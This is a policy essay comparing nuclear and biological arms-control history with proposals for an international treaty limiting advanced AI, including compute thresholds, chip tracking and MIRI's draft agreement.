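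In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to accept a partial ban on nuclear tests. The ban left out underground explosions, so it did not need on-site inspections, the issue that had stalled earlier talks. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that negotiators in Moscow then needed only 12 days. Khrushchev had also ambiguously linked the offer to a non-aggression pact, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), but the Soviet Union signed without one.

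The parties to the Limited Test Ban Treaty gave up the tests that were easiest to detect and most alarmed the public, but kept underground tests, which their weapons designers could use instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that fallout dropped towards natural levels. But underground testing became routine and helped both superpowers develop new weapons. Some of these tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that the two governments tacitly agreed to keep their disagreements about the leaks secret.

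By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. SALT I froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles and allowed new submarine missiles only as replacements for older ones. It did not limit warheads, and both sides kept fitting several to each missile, so their arsenals continued to grow. SALT II set broader limits in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both sides largely observed it until the United States abandoned its limits in 1986.

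The second agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences. A country with good defences might risk striking first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome them. Each side monitored the other with satellites. The United States announced in 2001 that it was leaving the treaty because it wanted defences against North Korean and Iranian missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and abolished a class of missiles, which could hit their targets with little warning. It took seven years to negotiate. Costlow points out that the American approach hardly changed between 1983 and 1987, while the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev transformed Soviet policy. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. In 2007 Russia began to complain that the treaty did not bind China, and by 2012 it was clear that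 Russia had tested a forbidden missile. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it withdrew five years later.

### Germs and gas

In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and feared that poorer states might come to see them as a cheap alternative. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

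After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Without inspections, the United States also had no way to show that it had kept its own word. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former facilities.

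The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, does have inspectors, who monitor the destruction of declared stocks and visit chemical plants. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, and the last of these were destroyed in 2023. But Syria's government used gas on its own people both before and after joining, and Britain holds Russia responsible for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

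### Which conditions mattered?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when governments want a limit and can make it work. Governments want a limit when a weapon's military value is low compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. They can make it work if the rule is clear, their forces can follow it in practice, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states need to agree. In a 2019 article on what nuclear arms control can teach about military AI, Maas instead emphasises that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get governments to act.

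Military value comes first on Scharre and Lamberth's list, and it explains well why governments banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible and far more useful. Governments also limited battleships and long-range missiles, which navies and nuclear planners valued above almost anything else, but they capped these weapons without abolishing them. The INF Treaty did abolish a class of missiles, though each side kept missiles on submarines and aircraft that could hit many of the same targets. The cases therefore suggest a looser condition, that great powers will give up a weapon if what they keep can serve most of the same purposes.

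Even that explanation does not fit the Soviet biological programme, because the Soviet Union had as little need for germ weapons as the United States did and built them anyway. Governments can disagree about how useful a weapon is, and it is hard to know in advance what a rival will decide.

The Second World War best shows why a clear line matters. Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid gas attacks and the bombing of cities, but they avoided only the gas attacks. The rule against gas was simple, while the rules on bombing allowed attacks on military targets near cities, and aircraft were too inaccurate to hit only those targets. In August 1940 German crews who had lost their way bombed central London by mistake, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and restraint soon collapsed. Rules requiring submarines to warn merchant ships also failed, because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning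 was easy to sink.

The SALT, ABM and INF treaties had complicated rules but still restrained the superpowers for years. Scharre and Lamberth explain this by noting that only two states had to agree and that the rules applied in peacetime, when neither side was fighting for survival. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain. Its ban seems simple, but it permits work on dangerous germs for defensive and other peaceful purposes, so intent can be all that separates a legal laboratory from an illegal one. This helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons programme behind civilian work.

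Having few parties made treaties easier to agree on, but it also left them vulnerable to the actions of states outside them. The ABM Treaty ended because of North Korea and Iran, and China was one of the reasons the INF Treaty, and later New START, came under strain. Multilateral treaties have lasted longer. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that the NPT has outlived many bilateral treaties between the United States and Russia. However, a treaty's survival can overstate its success. The Biological Weapons Convention survived partly because the Soviet Union broke it in secret and had no need to leave.

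The ability to check compliance was probably the most important of the practical conditions, but it did not always require inspectors. Satellites could count missile silos. Scharre and Lamberth note that the superpowers held back from an arms race in anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. They give the neutron bomb as a second example of unwritten restraint, though they say public protest stopped the American deployment. The lack of inspections was disastrous where a state could hide what it was doing, as with biological weapons. Even detection was not enough on its own to save a treaty. The United States knew about Russia's forbidden missile for years but could not get Russia to give it up.

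Maas's point about norms has some support, since France and China never signed the partial test ban but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. Experts are a less reliable safeguard. Seismologists made later test treaties possible by improving the detection of underground tests, but thousands of Soviet biologists helped their government break the Biological Weapons Convention.

The record also suggests a condition missing from these lists, which is that governments limit a weapon when they no longer expect to gain much from competing over it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument much like the historian Leopoldo Nuti's, that the NPT had to wait until the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In 1922 Japan expected to lose a naval race, and the American Congress did not want to pay for one. By 1936 Japan's admirals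 had got their way, and American and British leaders were confident of winning a race, so nobody tried very hard to save the naval treaty. The United States likewise left the ABM Treaty when Russia was too weak to do much in response.

### Were the treaties that collapsed worth having?

The Washington treaty restrained navies for 14 years, and the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30. Whether they were worth having depends on what the parties would have done without them.

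Costlow thinks the Washington treaty merely confirmed what governments had already decided. Britain had cut its naval budget, Congress wanted to save money, and Japan's navy minister was looking for an excuse to drop a building plan the country could not afford. But this is hard to reconcile with the Japanese navy's message, which he also quotes. The officers who wrote it expected a failed conference to bring a building competition "far keener than at present". Each government may have wanted to stop, but none could count on the others to stop as well, and the treaty gave them some assurance that the others would.

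His more serious charge is that the treaty did harm. Congress and the British government expected further limits and were slow to build even the ships the treaty allowed. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper argued that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was a reason to attack soon. Samuel Eliot Morison, a rear admiral who wrote a history of the US Navy in the war, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Many Japanese drew the opposite lesson after 1945. Their country had prospered under the treaties, and they thought it might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals.

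According to Dingman, present-day historians generally agree that the naval treaties saved money and improved relations while they lasted. He adds that the limits pushed American officers to rethink carriers and submarines, which later helped them win the war. The evidence suggests that the treaty was worth having in the 1920s and that most of the damage came afterwards, when Britain and the United States were slow to rearm against Japan, which had invaded Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the treaty. President Franklin Roosevelt got Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships in 1934, but they took years to build.

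The Biological Weapons Convention is a more troubling case, because the United States kept to the ban while its main rival, the Soviet Union, broke it on a huge scale. The United States gave up little by joining, since it had already decided to abandon these weapons. If a similar ban had covered a weapon that could decide a war, Soviet cheating would have put the United States in great danger.

There is a stronger case that the missile treaties were worthwhile, partly because of what happened after they ended. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and nuclear torpedo as answers to the missile defences that the United States had been free to build since leaving the ABM Treaty. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. Russia has since fired its Oreshnik missile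 at Ukraine, and the INF Treaty would have banned that missile too because of its range.

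## Does the nuclear model fit advanced AI?

Nuclear treaties depend on several conditions that diplomats did not have to negotiate, and advanced AI meets only some of them. A bomb needs a scarce material, and making that material takes large plants. Everyone can tell a bomb from a power station. Few organisations can build a bomb, and nearly all of them belong to governments. A country can have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons. Rival governments have also feared much the same disaster since Hiroshima.

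### Which assumptions carry over

Training a leading AI model takes specialised chips that few companies can make, and so many of them that they are hard to hide. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A one-gigawatt centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Such a site is much easier to find than Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors still cannot locate exactly.

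A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett also warns of distributed training, which splits one training run among many small clusters. If that method improves enough, even training may no longer need a large building.

The line between permitted and forbidden is much less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT forbids nuclear explosive devices, which nobody builds by accident, but AI developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Barnett concludes that governments may discover a point of no return only once they have passed it. Draft treaties therefore limit the amount of computation, which is easier to measure than a model's danger but only loosely related to it.

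Few actors can train the most capable models today, and most of them are in the United States and China, but they are private companies rather than states. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares their chief executives to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions. The harm from a nuclear launch is immediate, while the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

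Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than it seems. The NPT makes each state responsible for all the nuclear material on its territory, whoever owns it, and private companies run many inspected reactors. Commercial incentives are a larger difference between nuclear weapons and AI. No company sells warheads to the public, but AI companies earn more as their models improve, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint.

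Civilian use is the hardest condition to meet. Power reactors typically run on uranium that cannot fuel a bomb without further enrichment. AI has no comparable separation between civilian and military use, because the skill that lets a model repair software also helps it find weaknesses to attack. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) add that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A ban on training larger models would therefore sacrifice far more economic benefit than a ban on bombs did. Barnett's plan reduces this loss by letting people keep using existing models.

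Rival governments also disagree about the dangers of AI. Several of the scholars Hatz reviewed contrast this disagreement with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. Even then, agreement about the danger did not by itself produce restraint, and the superpowers built thousands of weapons in the 23 years between Hiroshima and the NPT. AI could in one respect give governments a stronger motive for restraint. A government that expected to lose control of its own system would have a reason not to build it, whatever its rival did, but governments that doubted the danger would not have this motive.

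### Uranium and chips compared

Advocates of compute governance, meaning control over access to computing power, treat chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium.

| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Rosatom (Russia), Urenco (Britain, Germany, the Netherlands), Orano (France) and CNNC (China) do nearly all commercial enrichment | Nvidia leads in design and TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing, using machines from ASML of the Netherlands |
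| Unit of account | Kilograms of the fissile isotope | Number of chips, or their combined computing power |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg for one bomb, by the IAEA's count | Now tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model, and falling |
| Physical traces | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can collect on swabs | Electricity use and heat, much like any other data centre |
| After use | Reactors burn it up, leaving plutonium in the spent fuel | The same chip can run any program until it wears out |

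In one way, chips are easier to control than centrifuges. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the manufacturing equipment. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built centrifuge plants despite export controls. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies have every incentive to catch up. They are still behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, had only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

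The location of the producers matters as much as their number. Russia and China enrich uranium, as do American allies, so neither side can control the supply alone. The chip supply chain, by contrast, runs through the United States and its partners. Washington can use it to slow China without any agreement, and has tried to do so through export rules. China has no similar way to slow American developers. Such a chokepoint helps one country deny technology to a rival, but it gives the two no shared means of restraining each other.

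Chips are in principle easier to count than nuclear material, because they come in discrete units and can't be diluted or lost in a pipe. But the volume of chips makes counting difficult. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, and the combined power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

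Smugglers appear to have already moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to trade data reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's figures. Horowitz and Kahn cite smuggling as evidence that governments cannot restrict chips the way they restrict uranium. But nuclear export controls were evaded too, and they were still worth having for the delay they caused.

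The most important difference, shown in the third row of the table, is that the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so nuclear inspectors can use much the same figure for decades.

### What chip controls cannot reach

A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model. Nuclear secrets have also leaked, but they were less useful by themselves. Libya, for instance, had a bomb design but not the material to build one.

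AI models can be copied, which also makes it hard to undo the mistake of training a dangerous one. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel, and the United States could monitor the work. But a government that deleted a dangerous model could not yet prove it to a rival, because training leaves copies on many chips and a developer might secretly keep one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and argues that an agreement has to stop such a model from being trained.

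Algorithms spread even more easily, because researchers publish them. Skilled people are a better target for control, because the group able to advance the most capable models is still fairly small. Barnett suggests that rivals would probably notice if a government recruited many of these people into a secret project. Inspectors could also interview them. Monitoring researchers would lose most of its value if AI systems took over the research, which the leading companies are trying to achieve.

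### How a compute threshold loses force

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule bans the training of an AI model or requires that it be monitored. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach the limit in about a month.

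A treaty with a fixed cap on training computation permits more capable models as training methods improve. If the cap is 10^24 operations and efficiency triples each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 10^24 × 3^*t* operations when governments signed the treaty. After three years that is 2.7 × 10^25, or 27 times the cap.

The rate of three is illustrative and probably too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates, and a higher estimate of 60, to the same cap.

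| Efficiency gain per year | What the cap allows after three years | Time until the cap allows what once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (illustration) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10^27 | 2 years |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.2 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

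At Ho's rate, the treaty would have to lower the cap to 10^21 FLOP after three years to keep its original effect. A single H100 could perform that much computation in about a month, so inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 1,000 chips would end up looking for individual chips.

All these rates are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found gains of 2 to 6 times a year. The highest figure in the table comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, where Barnett works. That figure measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show long trends, and some estimates assume that every company's methods are equally good.

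A cap on the size of training runs may also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up, developers limited to small runs would see less of it. But the experiments themselves used small runs, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude.

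Better training data works in the other direction. Ho thinks it accounts for much of the recent progress, and some of the best data comes from stronger models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. A cap would erode faster if smaller models could learn from existing models above it. This strengthens the case for agreeing on a limit before anyone trains a dangerous model.

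Barnett proposes lowering the cap over time and restricting research that makes training more efficient. The NPT contains no comparable limit on research, and non-nuclear-weapon states may study nuclear physics freely. Governments would have to decide which computer science is too dangerous to pursue and persuade each other that no secret laboratory was pursuing it. But Barnett doubts that restraint could last more than a few months without some limit on research.

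### Cheaper models and open weights

Using AI is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The longer report behind the finding, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the decline from 2023 and puts it at 47% a quarter, equivalent to about 13-fold a year.

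These are the costs of running a model, so they do not weaken a training cap directly. They matter once a dangerous model exists, because more people can afford its level of performance as the price falls.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimates that posted prices roughly halved in a year, and that the cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer models do more computation on each one. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across more than 3,000 models. Someone trying to evade a treaty would look for the cheapest way, so Epoch AI's figure is more relevant. But long, difficult tasks may not be getting cheaper nearly as fast as exam questions.

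Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, make containment even harder. As of December 2026, the best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that gap persists, governments have about a year from when a dangerous capability first appears until home computers can run it, after which inspecting data centres would do little to contain it.

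### What researchers use the analogy for

Hatz's review, published online in October 2025, is the most systematic account of how scholars use the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English that draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. The 43 qualifying works fall into four groups, covering the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries.

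Most of this research does not treat nuclear policy as a template. Some of it borrows concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Other researchers look for warnings in nuclear failures, or use old proposals to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. In 1946 an American committee proposed giving an international body a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activity, and a few scholars have revived the idea for AI.

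Hatz's selection of works favours this conclusion. The review included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations. An author who thought the comparison worthless would have little reason to write such a work. The review is therefore better evidence of how people who find the analogy useful apply it than of whether it is useful.

Even these authors disagree about how useful secrecy is. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war had at best limited success. Toby Ord is more sceptical. He points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concludes that developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe think secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. Many scholars doubt that inspectors could check software, but Mauricio Baker argues that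 verification might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips.

The most common proposal, an IAEA for AI, also attracts the most criticism. Supporters want a body that sets standards and conducts inspections. Critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and to how quickly AI changes, and many suggest combining features of several institutions instead. The reviewed works agree more on terminology. Most authors avoid calling the general competition over AI an arms race because so much of the technology is civilian.

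### The case that the analogy misleads

Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear model itself. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They also argue that a single crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises by degrees. A country with last year's AI model is not defenceless in the way a country without a bomb may be. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a widely used technology.

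Other critics think the comparison misrepresents the danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls the comparison with a sudden nuclear war "misleadingly simple" and suggests a comparison with nuclear winter instead, a chain of disruptions that is uncertain and hard to trace. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should first learn to govern AI at home, which they consider the harder and more urgent task for nuclear weapons too.

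The analogy can also encourage a race. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". Supporters of an AI treaty also cite nuclear history from the 1940s.

Defenders of the analogy reply that they are looking for lessons and never expected the two technologies to match. Hatz argues that finding that a nuclear policy doesn't suit AI is itself useful. Daley (2026) calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic" in *Proving the Negative*, which uses arms control to consider how much inspectors must see and what secrets they learn in the process.

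This is a good defense of the scholars but a weaker one of AI company leaders. OpenAI's founders and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have proposed an institution modeled on the IAEA, and the objections about chips and software apply to such an institution.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what AI will become. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their case is strongest against nuclear-style controls on AI in general, which would burden hospitals and banks with little benefit. It is weaker against a limit on only the largest training runs, because that limit targets the one kind of AI they think might resemble nuclear weapons.

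### Keeping others out or capping themselves

An AI version of the NPT could suit both the United States and China, since neither would want terrorists or small hostile states to have the most capable models. Hatz describes one proposal, "NPT+", that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI and share its benefits with the rest. Like the NPT, it would be accused of discriminating against the states it excludes. It would also leave the United States and China, the two states most likely to build superintelligence, free to do so.

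If the aim is to stop those two, a better comparison is with bilateral treaties such as SALT, the INF Treaty and New START, in which each superpower limited itself because the other did. But most of these treaties set limits high enough that modest cheating mattered little. A side that hid 100 warheads on top of the 1,550 allowed by New START would have gained almost nothing. A ban on superintelligence would set the limit at zero, and a single successful violation might give the violator a decisive advantage.

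Daley identifies a related weakness, which is that some of the bilateral treaties rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept parity or mutual vulnerability. The closest precedent for limiting something nobody has yet built is the Baruch Plan, the version of the 1946 proposal that the United States presented to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China could raise the same objection to a freeze on AI, because American companies have far more computing power.

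A rule for everyone else would still be necessary. Barnett suggests starting with an agreement between the United States and China, after which each would bring in its allies. With nuclear weapons, the superpowers did the reverse, restricting other states in 1968 and capping their own missiles only in 1972. Starting with two countries would also leave less time to recruit the others. At Ho's rate, a training run that only a few companies can afford today would need a thousandth of the computation in three years.

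## What would a treaty limiting AI say?

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They offer the text as an example for governments to negotiate from and describe many of its numbers as guesses. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the same limits.

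### A ban that covers everyone

Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Nobody knows exactly which step would produce it, so parties must also stop activities that "materially advance" towards it.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition. Parties would therefore presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This presumption avoids a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which a violation can depend on a laboratory's intent.

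MIRI modelled the article on Article I of the NPT, in which the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb. In substance, MIRI's article is closer to Article II, the promise not to build one, but it also binds the strongest states. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology early. It is a weak precedent, because armies could easily do without such lasers.

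### What developers could still train

The limits depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

In the monitored band, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the planned amount of computation before starting. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it worried them. They could also exempt projects they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold.

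The cap is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using those models.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but Anson Ho's later best guess is tenfold. At Ho's rate, a training run at the cap in December 2026 could match the capability that required about 10^25 FLOP in November 2025, when MIRI published the draft. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

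### Chips and research

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the banned level. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days.

A treaty limiting AI would let owners keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but a university laboratory might have to move its cluster to a monitored site and use it remotely. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onward, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many the world makes each year. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

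Article VIII restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undo the cap. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models, so governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. The restrictions on chips would affect a much larger group, at companies with about a million employees, though only a small share of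 those employees do the crucial research.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They would decide by consensus, appoint the head of the technical body and fund its regular budget. They could also amend the treaty by themselves. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

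In return, every party could keep using AI chips and existing models under supervision, and would gain some assurance that no rival was secretly building something more powerful.

The consensus rule weakens enforcement. Inspectors would need the council's approval to visit a suspected secret site at short notice, so China and the United States could each block visits to their own sites. The permanent members of the UN Security Council can protect themselves in the same way. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and letting each act on what it finds without the council's permission.

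*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a different governing body. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority could order an inspection, and any party could veto an amendment. Smaller states would find this version fairer. But other states could outvote the United States and China on inspections of their most secret facilities, and neither seems likely to agree to that.

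### States that stay out or leave

A state outside MIRI's agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Exporters would also need permission to sell it ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, such as phone processors. The state could still rent computing power in member states under supervision. The NPT is more lenient, since its members may sell nuclear material to outside states that accept safeguards on it.

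Under Article XII, if there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the facilities. Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

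Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. They reply that governments would act against such a threat anyway, and that clear conditions would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. One precedent they cite is the June 2025 bombing of Iran, which has left inspectors unable to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

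A party could leave after 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events", a phrase also used in the NPT, had endangered its supreme interests. During the notice period it would have to give up or disable its monitored chips and its chipmaking equipment. Leaving would not free it from the ban, because other states could still attack it for pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found.

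The terms might restrain a small country, but the United States or China could ignore them. The largest known AI data centre could perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour at 40% of its top speed. Inspectors could make a breakout harder by restricting the connections between chips, so that the chips could run existing models but not easily train new ones.

Scher and colleagues concede that breakout would take far longer, perhaps a decade or more, if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. Their draft treaty keeps both because of the benefits of existing AI. They also mention kill switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

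### A pause built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on hardware. Each chip would have an allowance of computation. Once the chip had used it up, it would slow down or stop until an oversight body issued a new licence. The body could refuse a licence to a developer that broke the rules. Governments would also keep a registry of chips, set production quotas and require cloud companies to check who was renting large amounts of computing power.

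A state that stayed out of the treaty could lose its supply of chips and the licences to run the chips it already had. Members would keep access to beneficial AI in return for joining, which Al Ramiah and colleagues compare to the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology.

They do not settle on one training limit or give conditions for ending the pause. They also do not say who would issue the licences, which matters a great deal because the licensor could switch off a country's computers. For export controls, they suggest a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and would probably see a council under either as American export policy endorsed by other countries.

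The technology is not ready either. Companies could add simple licences to existing chips through software updates within about a year, but a well-funded government might defeat them. Tamper-proof versions need several more years of research.

### Inspectors without a halt

An agency could also set standards and inspect companies without stopping anyone from training larger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "IAEA for AI" at a summit in New Delhi, as Kalak (2026) reported in *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*.

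The agency that Brundage describes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* would track the supply of chips to locate the largest data centres. Its inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was smuggling out model weights, and would audit AI systems against safety and security standards. Its staff would come from many countries and would only establish facts, so that rival governments could trust their findings.

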